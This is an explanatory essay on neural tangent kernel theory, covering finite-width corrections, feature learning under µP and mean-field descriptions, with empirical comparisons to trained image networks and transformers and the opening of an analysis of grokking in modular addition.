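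Karkada and colleagues used this formula to predict learning curves on CIFAR-5m (millions of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet without building the kernel matrix. They predicted the size of the error, whereas much of the earlier theory gave only its rate of decline. Estimating the target's shares still requires labelled examples.

For the formula to work, the constants $c_k$ must fall quickly enough with degree, the data must look roughly Gaussian, and, for some kernels, including the ReLU NTK, the data must also vary in many directions. Oddly, agreement gets worse as the data get simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data, because the simpler datasets are less Gaussian.

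They also trained three-layer ReLU networks in the feature-learning regime, where the fixed-kernel theory shouldn't apply. The eigenvalues still predicted the order in which these networks learned different polynomials. With a fixed kernel, the time needed to learn a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/\lambda$, but in these networks it was proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$. A pattern with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller would therefore take ten times as long to learn instead of a hundred. The kernel seems able to predict the order of learning even in networks whose training it otherwise describes badly. Each of these networks learned a single polynomial, so it isn't clear how far this extends to ordinary labels.

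### The spread of an ensemble

Infinitely wide networks in an ensemble make different predictions because they start from different random functions. At finite width, their predictions also vary because each network starts with a slightly different kernel. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate these two sources of variance. The variance from the starting functions remains at infinite width, while the parts that involve differences between kernels shrink in proportion to 1/width. They measured this rate of decline on small subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

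They then compared ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of linearised ones, in which a straight-line approximation in the weights replaces each network. After training on 1,000 MNIST images, fully connected networks of width 1,024 reached 91.4 per cent accuracy and their linearised versions reached 91.5 per cent. Convolutional networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 39.7 per cent, and their linearised versions reached 36.4 per cent.

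The two kinds of ensemble also detected unfamiliar images about equally well. The usual measure is the chance that the members' predictions differ more for an unfamiliar image than for a familiar one. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, this was 0.79 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.81 for the linearised one when the unfamiliar images came from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes. With house numbers from SVHN, it was 0.52 and 0.53, so both ensembles were close to guessing. Since the linearised ensemble matched the ordinary one where it failed as well as where it succeeded, the theory is probably describing something real about the ordinary ensemble.

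These networks were trained on only 1,000 examples, though, and their widths were close to that number or not much below it, which is unusual in practice. Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a much larger image network, a WideResNet, on all of CIFAR-10. Removing one source of initialization noise still changed how well the ensemble detected unfamiliar images, but they don't claim that their assumptions hold in this setting.

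### Where image networks and their kernels part

Researchers initially hoped that kernels would account for most of what image networks can do. In 2019 Arora and colleagues made the first exact comparison between kernels and trained networks on the whole of CIFAR-10, using convolutional networks with 1,024 channels (the convolutional equivalent of width). To keep the comparison fair, they left out standard aids such as data augmentation and batch normalisation, so the accuracies are well below what practitioners were getting at the time.

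| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, with pooling | Kernel, with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The results without pooling are more informative than the best scores that most accounts of this experiment quote, 83.75 per cent for a network and 77.43 for a kernel. Without pooling, the kernel beats the network at three, four and six layers. As layers are added, the network improves by about 15 points overall, while the kernel stays about the same and ends up 11 points behind. Depth helps these networks in some way that their kernels don't capture. The kernels do reflect the benefit of pooling, which raises accuracy substantially for both.

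We can't tell from a six-point gap at one dataset size whether more data would close it. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how fast the error falls with more data. They trained a small convolutional network, its infinite-width kernel, and its empirical NTK at initialization on the dog and horse classes of CIFAR-5m. In each case the error fell roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.

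| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 64 channels | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Empirical NTK at the start | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

With exponents like these, the network's advantage over the kernel grows as the amount of data increases. The exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024, and it ranged from 0.262 to 0.333 when the learning rate was changed. All of these values are better than the kernel's. Two earlier groups, led by Paccolat and Ortiz-Jiménez, had already found that networks improve faster with data than their empirical kernels do. Neither group had tested the infinite-width kernel, so it was still possible that wide networks behaved like the infinite-width limit.

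Vyas and colleagues scaled the weights in a way that guarantees convergence to the kernel, so a wide enough network will have approximately the kernel's error. If a narrower network has a lower error than the kernel, extra width must eventually make it worse. They saw this with 4,000 training images, where the error first fell with width and then rose towards the kernel's. The effect was stronger when they trained networks to classify house numbers as odd or even, using only 1,000 images and up to 4,096 channels. In these cases, the network that is more regular and easier to calculate is also less accurate. They present these results as examples and don't claim that the same happens for every dataset and architecture.

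### How the kernel changes during training

These gaps would make sense if the kernel changed during training, and several groups have observed that it does. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel of ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared the kernel at two moments by treating the two matrices of scores as vectors and measuring the angle between them, which ignores changes in overall scale. They also trained the network normally up to some moment, linearised it there and finished training with the linear version. If the linear version does as well as the full network, the network can reach that performance without further changes to the kernel.

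The kernel changed quickly during the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data). Within three or four epochs, it outperformed the starting kernel by a factor of three. Linearised training matched full training if it began after the network had completed 15 to 45 per cent of its usual training time. An account that uses only the starting kernel leaves out this early period, when much of the useful learning takes place.

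Vyas and colleagues found instead that the kernel kept improving at a steady rate through most of training, rather than quickly at first and then more slowly. They measured this by taking the kernel at various times and using it to fit the whole training set. The two groups used different tasks and scaled their weights differently, so both may be right about their own networks. The disagreement matters little for the fixed-kernel theory, because neither group found a kernel that stayed fixed.

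### Why fixed features can need so much data

The kernel of a wide ReLU network can in principle fit any labels on distinct inputs, but it needs too many examples to learn some functions, such as parity functions.

Suppose each input is a list of 30 numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of five of them. The learner isn't told which five. There are 142,506 ways to choose five positions from 30, and each choice gives a different function, uncorrelated with the rest. These functions all have the same learnability under the NTK of a fully connected network, because the kernel depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, and reordering the positions changes neither. Since their total learnability can't exceed the number of training examples, $n$, each function has a learnability of at most $n/142{,}506$.

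Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that the squared error is at least $(1-L)^2$, where $L$ is the learnability of the target. An error of 0.25 therefore requires $L$ to be at least one half, which takes more than 71,000 examples. They also show that when the label is the product of all the input coordinates, a kernel needs about a quarter of all possible inputs to reach the same error, and this number doubles with every added coordinate.

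Thirty examples are almost certainly enough to identify the five relevant positions, so very little of this difficulty comes from the data. Each wrong choice of five positions agrees with the true labels on about half of all inputs, so each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. A learner that used the labels to find the relevant positions could ignore the other 25. It could also work in stages, multiplying two of the relevant inputs, then multiplying the result by a third, and so on. A kernel's similarity scores are fixed before any labels are available, so it can't build these intermediate products or give more weight to the relevant positions.

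This argument proves that the kernel needs many examples, but not that gradient descent on a finite network needs fewer. Gradient descent does not work by trying every combination of five positions, and parity is a standard example of a function that is hard for common learning algorithms to learn. If finite networks do find useful intermediate quantities, we would expect the better exponents that Vyas and colleagues measured on images, but other explanations are possible.

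### "Can't learn features"

The post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, on the discussion site LessWrong, turns this into a general objection to the theory ("GP" stands for Gaussian process). Learning features here means that neurons inside the network come to represent things relevant to the task, such as curves, elements of grammar or cats. In the NTK limit, the function each inner neuron computes doesn't change during training. A neuron that detects cars would therefore have to do so by chance from the start, and such a chance match is extremely unlikely for anything complicated.

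The author adds an argument from transfer learning, which means training a network on one task and then adapting it to another with less data. This works because the network carries useful features over to the new task. If the features never change during training, the author argues, the network has no learned features to carry over, so the theory leaves out something practitioners routinely rely on.

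In the comments, one commenter doubted that the output could change while the inner neurons stayed the same, and then questioned whether this would still hold after many steps of training. The author pointed to the proof in the original NTK paper, which covers training of any length, and the commenter accepted it. But the commenter still distrusted the interpretation, because interpretability researchers often find features in weighted combinations of many neurons, and such a combination might change a lot even if no single neuron does.

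Small changes in individual neurons can add up to a large change in a weighted sum of their activations. Suppose 10,000 neurons have activations of about 1, and each activation moves by 0.01 during training. We can weight each neuron by $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, choosing the sign to match the direction in which it moves. The weighted movements then add up to $10{,}000\times0.01\times0.01=1$. The original activations are unrelated to these signs, so they mostly cancel, and their weighted sum also has a size of about 1. Along this one direction, the change is therefore as large as the original weighted sum.

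The author conceded that some combinations change noticeably, but suspected, without proof, that only those tied to the network's own output do. Most combinations would stay the same. Since the kernel is still fixed, such a change doesn't alter how the network generalises from the next set of labels.

On transfer learning, the author also conceded that saying "can't do it at all" had been careless, after the commenter pointed out that the starting point affects the final answer. In the fixed-kernel formula, the final answer is the kernel prediction from the new labels plus a leftover from the starting function, which here is the function learned on the first task. The leftover doesn't depend on the new labels, so if we reverse the sign of every new label, the kernel prediction changes sign but the leftover stays the same. A leftover that used to help would then make the answer worse. The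 author says that eyes must be related to the output in the same way in both tasks, and that it isn't enough for both tasks to involve eyes. A network that had learned to detect eyes wouldn't have this problem.

The commenter's remaining argument, an empirical one, was that if kernels perform nearly as well as networks, then either networks don't need to learn features or the theorem doesn't mean what it seems to mean. In reply, the author cited a study that computed the kernel prediction for finite networks and compared it with ordinary training. The kernel did worse by 0.5 percentage points on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on a subset of ImageNet. The gap widened as the task got harder, as the author's view would suggest, and the commenter moved somewhat towards that view.

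Someone else suggested that car detectors might exist at the start, citing the lottery ticket results, in which researchers find well-performing subnetworks inside random networks by deleting connections. The author replied that such detectors would be far too rare to matter. The kernel is an average over all neurons, so a handful of useful ones among an astronomical number hardly affects it. Deleting connections searches for the useful neurons, which fixed-kernel training never does.

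The post's main claim still holds after the discussion, but in a narrower form. A network in this limit can't adapt its similarity scores to a task, although its activations change slightly in directions connected with its output. The author also recommends a different infinite-width limit in which features do change.

### Corrections for finite width

One reply to the post is that it describes a defect of the limit that finite networks don't share. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a book by Roberts and Yaida based on research with Hanin, takes this position. It treats the infinite-width result as the first term of a series and calculates the corrections to it. The size of these corrections depends on depth divided by width, so networks that are deep for their width depart furthest from the limit. Asked in the comments whether larger networks should stop learning features,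 the LessWrong post's author similarly replies that larger networks usually get deeper as well as wider, and that the kernel only becomes fixed if depth divided by width goes to zero.

The leading correction comes from keeping one more term in the approximation of the network. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the start, and $H(x)$ the matrix of second derivatives. When the weights move by $\Delta$, the gradient becomes about $g(x)+H(x)\Delta$, and the kernel changes by

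$$\Delta K(x,x')\approx g(x)^{\top}H(x')\,\Delta+g(x')^{\top}H(x)\,\Delta$$

Gradient descent moves the weights along the gradients of the training examples, so to this order $\Delta=\sum_j b_j\,g(x_j)$. The coefficients $b_j$ depend on the network's errors, and therefore on the labels. Once we substitute this sum for $\Delta$, the similarity of two inputs also depends on the labels, which is the weakest form of feature learning. For example, networks trained on the same photographs for different tasks would end up with different kernels, although they share one at infinite width.

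For a network of fixed depth, the correction to the fixed-kernel theory is usually about as large as 1/width. Kobayashi and colleagues note that the proofs only guarantee a rate of $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$, but that experiments, including their own, show the faster rate. The correction also grows with depth, because each layer adds to it. A network with five layers of 500 neurons has a depth-to-width ratio of 0.01, so the first correction should be small and the next one much smaller. With 50 layers of 100 neurons, the ratio is 0.5 and later corrections are no longer small compared with earlier ones, so stopping after the first gives an unreliable answer.

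The scale of the starting weights also affects how closely a network follows the fixed-kernel theory. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, studied fully connected networks of varying depth. When the starting weights made gradients grow from layer to layer, the kernels of sufficiently deep networks were random at the start and changed a lot during training. When gradients shrank from layer to layer, the theory held, but deep networks soon became impossible to train.

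The series probably does not describe the networks people use. The 21-layer networks in Arora and colleagues' experiment had a depth-to-width ratio of only 0.02, yet they beat their kernels by 6 points with pooling and 11 without. The size of the training set is probably part of the reason. Vyas and colleagues argue that the corrected theories still need much wider networks than practitioners use, especially with training sets of realistic size. They also found that the kernel's higher-order analogues changed significantly in their networks, although some of these theories assume that only the kernel changes. The correction accurately describes how feature learning begins, but one or two extra terms are probably not enough to describe a network that has learned a great deal.

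### When to trust the fixed-kernel account

The most important condition is how large the width is relative to the amount of data. Vyas and colleagues point out that networks and their kernels are equivalent when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but nearly all practical networks are much narrower than that. A layer of 2,000 neurons is very wide for a training set of a hundred examples but narrow for one of a million. This helps explain why the theory did so well in the demonstrations with a sine curve or a few points on a circle.

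The depth must also be small compared with the width, and the starting weights must keep gradients at about the same size from layer to layer. Learning rates must be small even for infinitely wide networks. Fort and colleagues cite earlier work in which such networks left the kernel solution, and did better than it, when the learning rate was above a certain threshold. The labels also matter, because changing the kernel can help only a little if most of the target lies along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, but can help a lot if the target is something like parity.

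Anyone who has the network can check most of this by comparing its kernel on a few hundred inputs before and after training. If the two kernels differ by more than scale, the starting kernel can't be the whole explanation. If they are nearly the same, training a linearised copy on the same data shows whether the predictions match too. A network that fails this test when trained from scratch may still pass it during brief fine-tuning, as some language models do, because its weights start from a trained state and don't have far to move.

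## Can an infinitely wide network learn features, and do real networks approach that limit?

An infinitely wide network can learn features. They freeze in the NTK limit because of the factor in front of the output, and a smaller factor lets them move at any width. To see why, take the one-hidden-layer network again and leave its output factor $c$ open:

$$f(x) = c\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$$

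Suppose training has to raise the output for one input by 1. The hidden neurons can do this with little movement if every activation shifts by a small amount $\delta$, upwards where $a_i$ is positive and downwards where it is negative. A typical $a_i$ has size 1, so the $n$ shifts add about $cn\delta$ to the output, which means

$$\delta \approx \frac{1}{cn}$$

With $c=1/\sqrt n$, as in the NTK limit, each activation has to move by only $1/\sqrt n$, but with $c=1/n$ each has to move by about 1, however wide the network is. Activations typically start at a size of about 1, so this change is about as large as the activations themselves. Training the outgoing weights instead doesn't avoid this, because the same sum applies to them.

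With an output factor of $c=1/n$, the gradient for each neuron shrinks as $1/n$, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to $n$ to keep the neurons moving. Raising the learning rate without shrinking the output factor wouldn't work. If the factor stayed at $1/\sqrt n$ and 10,000 neurons each moved by 1, the output would jump by about 100.

The smaller factor also makes the network's output before training vanish at infinite width. The $n$ random contributions mostly cancel and add up to about $\sqrt n$, so dividing by $n$ leaves about $1/\sqrt n$. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, prove that every feature-learning limit of the kind they study starts from zero output, and that its output stays free of randomness during training. Two infinitely wide networks that see the same data in the same order therefore end up computing the same function,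 whereas in the NTK limit each network is a random draw from a distribution. This means that a theory of the average network also describes each individual network in the feature-learning limit.

Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that changes only the output multiplier, at a fixed width. A network with 200 hidden neurons learns to match the output of one with three. With a small multiplier, the weights of the 200 neurons grow and cluster around the directions of the three neurons' weights. They hardly move when the multiplier is 300 times larger, although the error still falls.

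### What µP sets for each layer

Yang and Hu also studied other scalings of fully connected networks of any depth, letting three things vary as powers of the width: a multiplier on each layer's weights, the size of the starting weights, and the learning rate. Some choices make the activations or outputs grow without bound, and others keep training from changing the function. They prove that each remaining choice leads to exactly one of two limits. Either the last hidden layer's activations change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, or a fixed kernel governs training.

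If training moves the activations of a width-$n$ network by $n^{-r}$, then in the infinite-width limit $r=0$ gives feature learning and any positive $r$ gives a kernel. The NTK scaling has $r=1/2$. A scaling with $r=0.1$ also gives a kernel in the limit, but at a width of a million its activations would still move by about 0.25. The classification therefore describes the limit, and a finite network whose limit is a kernel can still learn plenty of features.

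The proof assumes a tanh or smoothed ReLU nonlinearity and a number of training steps that stays fixed as the width grows. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result from plain gradient descent to adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. The divide between feature learning and kernel behaviour remains, but a nonlinear counterpart replaces the usual kernel limit.

The default settings of PyTorch, a widely used software library, lead to a kernel limit. Their learning rate must shrink as $1/n$ with the width $n$ to keep training stable, and in the limit the features then don't change during training. Yang and Hu also prove that pretraining is useless in any kernel limit if the output layer is then replaced, even when fine-tuning trains the whole network.

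Their alternative, the maximal update parametrisation (µP), lets every layer change as much as it can without making training unstable. For plain gradient descent, the table converts their exponents into the typical size of a starting weight and its learning rate, omitting constants.

| Weights | Starting size, NTK | Starting size, µP | Learning rate, NTK | Learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
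| Input to first hidden layer | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $n$ |
| Hidden layer to hidden layer | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/n$ | $1$ |
| Last hidden layer to output | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |

The only differences under µP are that the output weights start smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$ and the layers below them have a learning rate $n$ times higher.

Features can change a great deal even though each weight between hidden layers stays close to its initial value. At a width of 10,000, such a weight starts at about 0.01, and a step of µP training changes it by about 0.0001, or one per cent. But 10,000 of these changes add up at each neuron in the next layer and shift its input by about 1.

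Yang and Hu computed the µP limit exactly for Word2Vec, an early method that represents each word as a list of numbers. In the NTK limit, the names of American cities and states were scattered almost at random, while networks in the feature-learning regime separated the two groups, more clearly as width increased. On word analogies, the infinite µP network outperformed both the NTK and the finite networks, and the finite networks approached its score as they got wider.

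A parametrisation is a rule for getting from one width to another, so a single network can belong to both the NTK and µP families. *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) widened one 64-channel convolutional network by each rule, training on CIFAR-10 for a few epochs. Test loss got worse with width under the NTK rule and better under µP, so in this comparison, at least, the harm came from the rule for widening the network.

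### Neurons and the field they make

With frozen features, the kernel was enough to describe training. Once neurons move, we need to know where they go, and mean-field theory gives a way to work this out. Take the network with the $1/n$ factor and a learning rate proportional to $n$. The two factors cancel, and the incoming weights of neuron $i$ follow

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -\sum_j \left(f(x_j)-y_j\right)a_i\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x_j)\,x_j$$

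The outgoing weight $a_i$ follows a similar equation. Other neurons enter the right-hand side only through the errors, $f(x_j)-y_j$, which are the same for every neuron. These errors are the field that each neuron responds to, and they depend on the average of all the neurons. Removing one neuron changes that average by only about $1/n$, so at infinite width no single neuron affects the field.

We can solve this loop by finding a history of errors that is consistent with itself. We first guess how the errors will change over the whole of training. Using that guess, we follow a neuron from each possible starting point and average the neurons' contributions to get the network's output at every moment. The guess is correct if the errors in this output match it. The solution is a distribution over neurons that changes as training proceeds.

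Dmitry and Lauren, in *Mean field sequence*, a series of posts on using this theory for interpretability, compare the loop to a market, in which each buyer reacts to a price that all the buyers and sellers together determine. They also tested the theory on a toy problem, training a wide network on a function of two inputs and plotting each neuron's two incoming weights as a point. The points formed a clover leaf. Then they trained 2,048 fresh neurons separately, each reacting only to the field of the finished network. The new neurons formed the same shape, and their combined loss was very similar to the original network's. When Dmitry and Lauren used the field of a network closer to the fixed-kernel regime, the new neurons didn't match the old ones.

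In deeper networks, a neuron depends on how the layers around it are changing as well as on the errors. The field therefore also includes the similarities between activations in each layer, for every pair of training examples and every pair of moments in training. It includes a matching set of similarities for the gradients. Neurons within a layer still behave like independent draws from one distribution.

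Dmitry and Lauren consider it meaningless to ask whether a real model is in this regime or the kernel regime, because both are properties of infinite networks, and the theorems that connect them to finite networks require widths far beyond any real model. Researchers can still check whether particular measurements stop changing as networks get wider.

### A test across widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran the main test of this kind in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks of many widths under µP, mostly on fresh data so that the networks couldn't memorise a small training set. Nobody can train an infinite network, so they used their widest network as a stand-in and checked that the differences between successive widths kept shrinking.

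| Data | Network | Width close to the limit | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | 18-layer image network | 128 | one pass |
| ImageNet | 18-layer image network | about 512 | four passes, with heavily altered images |
| Wikitext-103 | 4-layer transformer | about 4,000 | one pass |

These widths are realistic. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, reached widths of about 4,000 in their early years, and GPT-3 went up to 12,288. Harder tasks, though, required wider networks.

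Vyas and colleagues also compared networks on individual test images and hidden words. The score that each network gave to the correct answer approached the widest network's score, as average loss had. This is a stronger result than matching the mean and spread of an ensemble because it concerns particular predictions, but it doesn't explain why a network made them.

In the CIFAR-5m networks, the inputs to the neurons of a late layer followed a bell curve before training and a clearly different curve afterwards, a change that a fixed-kernel limit can't explain. The new curve had nearly the same shape at every large width. The similarities between pairs of images, calculated from the hidden activations, also converged as width grew. So did the transformers' attention matrices, which record how much each position in a text draws on every other.

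These measurements all pool the neurons or compare inputs in pairs. Two networks could agree on all of them even if no neuron in one had a counterpart in the other, and we can't learn from that agreement what any feature represents. Vyas and colleagues suggest that infinite-width theory may help explain phenomena such as induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue repeated sequences, but they didn't test this.

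On ImageNet and on language, the loss curves of all widths matched early in training, then the narrowest network fell behind, followed by the next narrowest. Vyas and colleagues found that the loss late in training closely fitted $Cn^{-\beta}+D$, where $n$ is the width and $D$ is the loss at infinite width. The good fit is evidence that a limit exists. However, a theory of small corrections around the limit predicts $\beta=1$ for every task, and the measured exponents differed from 1 and from each other. Explaining how finite networks depart from this limit therefore requires a separate theory.

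The networks converged less reliably with width when they reused data. When they trained for many passes on 200,000 images, their training losses didn't converge even at the largest widths, although their test losses did. With 50,000 images and noise in half the labels, some ensembles of narrower networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

### Variance and bias

A finite network's output can differ from the infinite network's in two ways. First, it varies with the random starting weights. This variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes it. Second, the average itself can differ from the infinite network's output, a gap that Vyas and colleagues call the bias of narrower width.

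For narrow networks, the bias was much larger than the variance. An ensemble did better than its members, but in the ImageNet experiments adding more than about three networks made little further difference, and on fresh data a single wide network still beat an ensemble of narrow ones. The infinite network therefore doesn't behave like the average of many narrow networks, and using it to predict that average late in training would underestimate the loss.

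To find where the bias comes from, they studied small networks learning a quadratic function with nearly fixed features. The eigenvalues of the average kernel were almost the same at every width, but the eigenvectors changed. In narrower networks, more of the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which are slow to learn. They found the same difference in the kernels of their trained CIFAR-5m networks. A narrow network therefore seems to lag behind partly because its kernel fits the task less well.

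If a small network and a large one both follow µP and their loss curves still overlap, a researcher can measure outputs or similarities between inputs in the small network and expect the results to hold in the large one. After the curves separate, some qualitative patterns may carry over, but the measured values won't.

Their result also assumes the same length of training at every width. But developers usually train larger models on more data, and Simon and colleagues think a theory of that practice probably needs a limit in which data and model size grow together. A small model and a large one that each finish their usual training runs could therefore differ more than these experiments suggest.

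### Why learning rates transfer

µP is best known for letting engineers find a good learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one, where trying many values would be expensive. The best learning rate barely changes with width under µP, whereas it shifts under the usual scalings. This is puzzling because wide networks also reach a lower loss than narrow ones, so their training must differ in some way.

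Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, looked for something that does stay the same. They measured sharpness, the curvature of the error surface in the direction where it curves most. Sharpness limits how large the learning rate can be. In a simple bowl with curvature $s$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the lowest point by $1-\eta s$, so training diverges if $\eta$ is more than $2/s$.

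Under µP, sharpness rose early in training to about $2/\eta$ and hovered there, at almost the same level for every width. Under the NTK scaling, it rose less in wider networks. Noci and colleagues explain this through the empirical NTK. For squared loss, this kernel has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the main part of the curvature, so if the kernel can't change, sharpness can't rise much.

Other quantities varied with width. They used a network of width 4,096 to approximate the infinite-width limit and found that the gap in loss kept growing during training, and the gap in the kernel's largest eigenvalue grew roughly as the square of the training time. The best learning rate still transferred across widths despite these growing gaps.

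Successful transfer therefore isn't evidence that anyone understands a network's internals, such as the features it has learned. The learning rate is a single number, and in these experiments networks shared the best value even though their losses and kernels diverged. The paper's theory supports the same conclusion, since it shows that µP makes the training equations independent of width in a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, which can only compute linear functions.

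The account of transfer is also incomplete. Late in training, sharpness began to fall at a time that depended on width, and the best learning rate shifted slightly. Noci and colleagues show that consistent sharpness and transfer occur together, but leave open whether other factors matter. Simon and colleagues cite 2025 papers by Ghosh and colleagues and by Hayou as further evidence that a few such statistics settle quickly as width grows and approximately determine the best settings. They add that the original theory describes what happens at large enough widths, whereas the usefulness of transfer depends on how soon those widths are reached.

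Transformers raise a further difficulty because they can grow through more attention heads, larger heads, longer text or more layers, and each may have its own limit. If each layer's contribution shrinks as $1/\text{depth}$, signals change smoothly from layer to layer in the limit. If it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$, they follow something like a random walk. Simon and colleagues report that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two rules, and that it isn't clear which limit matters more. Noci and colleagues tested the second rule on image transformers and found that the best learning rate shifted with depth. Each transformer block contains several layers, which under that rule are close to the fixed-kernel regime.

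### What realism costs

The feature-learning limit is a better model of real networks, but it is much harder to solve. For 1,000 training examples, the NTK is a table of a million numbers that we can compute before training. The mean-field description of a deep network needs similarities between every pair of examples at every pair of training steps. For 1,000 steps, that is a trillion numbers per layer, and each depends on the others. Atanasov and colleagues illustrate the full theory with a linear network learning two classes of CIFAR images. For realistic networks, Vyas and colleagues and Noci and colleagues each trained a very wide network and treated it as infinite, so they still had to train a network.

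In a discussion on LessWrong, Roberts, who wrote *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* with Yaida, pointed out that many of the book's tools fail for networks that use µP, including its formula for the state of the network at the end of training. He suggested, with a smiley, that people who care about safety might therefore be harming their own cause by using µP. He also argued that the NTK scaling is close to what practitioners use.

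Another participant replied that the book's methods gain accuracy by weakening the network, because they work better closer to the fixed-kernel limit, where the network does the least of the feature learning that worries safety researchers. Roberts's side answered that many successful networks have a small ratio of depth to width, so the first correction to the kernel should describe them fairly well. They added that very deep networks vary too much from one random start to another under both scalings.

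Roberts is right about the mathematics, and a rough theory that can be solved may be more useful than an accurate one that can't. But some trained image networks with a small ratio still beat their kernels by wide margins, which weakens his claim about small ratios. The safety argument also has a gap, because the choice between µP and the NTK scaling matters only when the network grows. Atanasov and colleagues' network with 64 channels belonged to both families, so the rule they planned to use for widening it had no effect on how hard its internals were to understand. When the network does grow, the NTK scaling makes the mathematics easier by making the larger network learn fewer features. A developer would have to accept a worse model to get that benefit, and the theory would still explain little about the better models that other developers trained.

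## Can the feature-learning limit explain an algorithm that a network has learned?

The feature-learning limit explains a large part of the algorithm that networks learn for one small task, modular addition. Researchers had already worked out how small trained networks do this task, so we can compare the theory with a known answer.

### Addition on a circle

The network receives two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to $P-1$, and has to give the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $P$. With $P=113$, a common choice, there are 12,769 possible pairs. Researchers often train on a random 30 per cent of them, about 3,830 pairs, and test on the rest, as in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026).

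At first the network fits its training pairs but fails on the others, as if it had memorised part of a table. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs suddenly rises. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Small transformers that have grokked the task turn addition into rotation, as Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found. The network places $a$ on a circle at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega=2\pi k/P$ and the whole number $k$ is a frequency. It represents this point by $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$, does the same for $b$, and combines them using identities such as

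$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b$$

The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by summing $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$ over several frequencies $\omega$. The score is highest when $c$ is correct, even if $a+b$ wraps around, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

When $P=5$, the answer to $3+4$ is 2. Frequency 1 gives 2 a score of 1, gives 1 and 3 a score of 0.31, and gives 0 and 4 a score of $-0.81$. Frequency 2 also gives 2 a score of 1 but swaps the other two scores. The scores add up to 2 for the correct answer and $-0.5$ for every wrong one. With $P=113$, a single frequency would put the correct answer only 0.0015 ahead of its neighbours, so the network needs several. Transformers use three to eight, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), while plain networks with one hidden layer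 use about $P/2$.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing Fourier components (the parts of the computation at particular frequencies) and measuring the effect. They also divided training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the sudden improvement comes during cleanup. By then the network has already built the parts that add correctly, but leftovers of the memorised solution interfere with them. The network therefore changes gradually inside, even though its accuracy jumps.

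Finding such an algorithm depends on knowing which features to look for. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the choice of Fourier transform. Only a few frequencies matter in the transform suited to multiplication. The network turns multiplication into addition using a kind of logarithm. A theory that predicted the right features would have prevented the confusion.

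### How the theory arrives at Fourier features

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive the features for a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. Its score for the answer $c$ is

$$f_c(a,b)=\sum_i r_{ci}\left(w_i(a)+v_i(b)\right)^2$$

Here $w_i(a)$ and $v_i(b)$ are the weights from the two input numbers to neuron $i$, and $r_{ci}$ is its outgoing weight for the answer $c$.

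They took this network from Andrey Gromov, who had found a solution in which the weights are cosines. To see how that solution adds, suppose that $w_i(a)=\cos(\omega a+\alpha)$ and $v_i(b)=\cos(\omega b+\beta)$. Squaring their sum gives several terms, one of which is $\cos(\omega(a+b)+\alpha+\beta)$. If the outgoing weight is $\cos(\omega c+\alpha+\beta)$, and the phases $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary randomly from neuron to neuron, the average over neurons is

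$$\tfrac12\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

All the other terms, which make up most of what each neuron contributes, cancel in the average over neurons. No single neuron adds the two numbers. Mean-field theory is well suited to this kind of mechanism because it describes the population of neurons.

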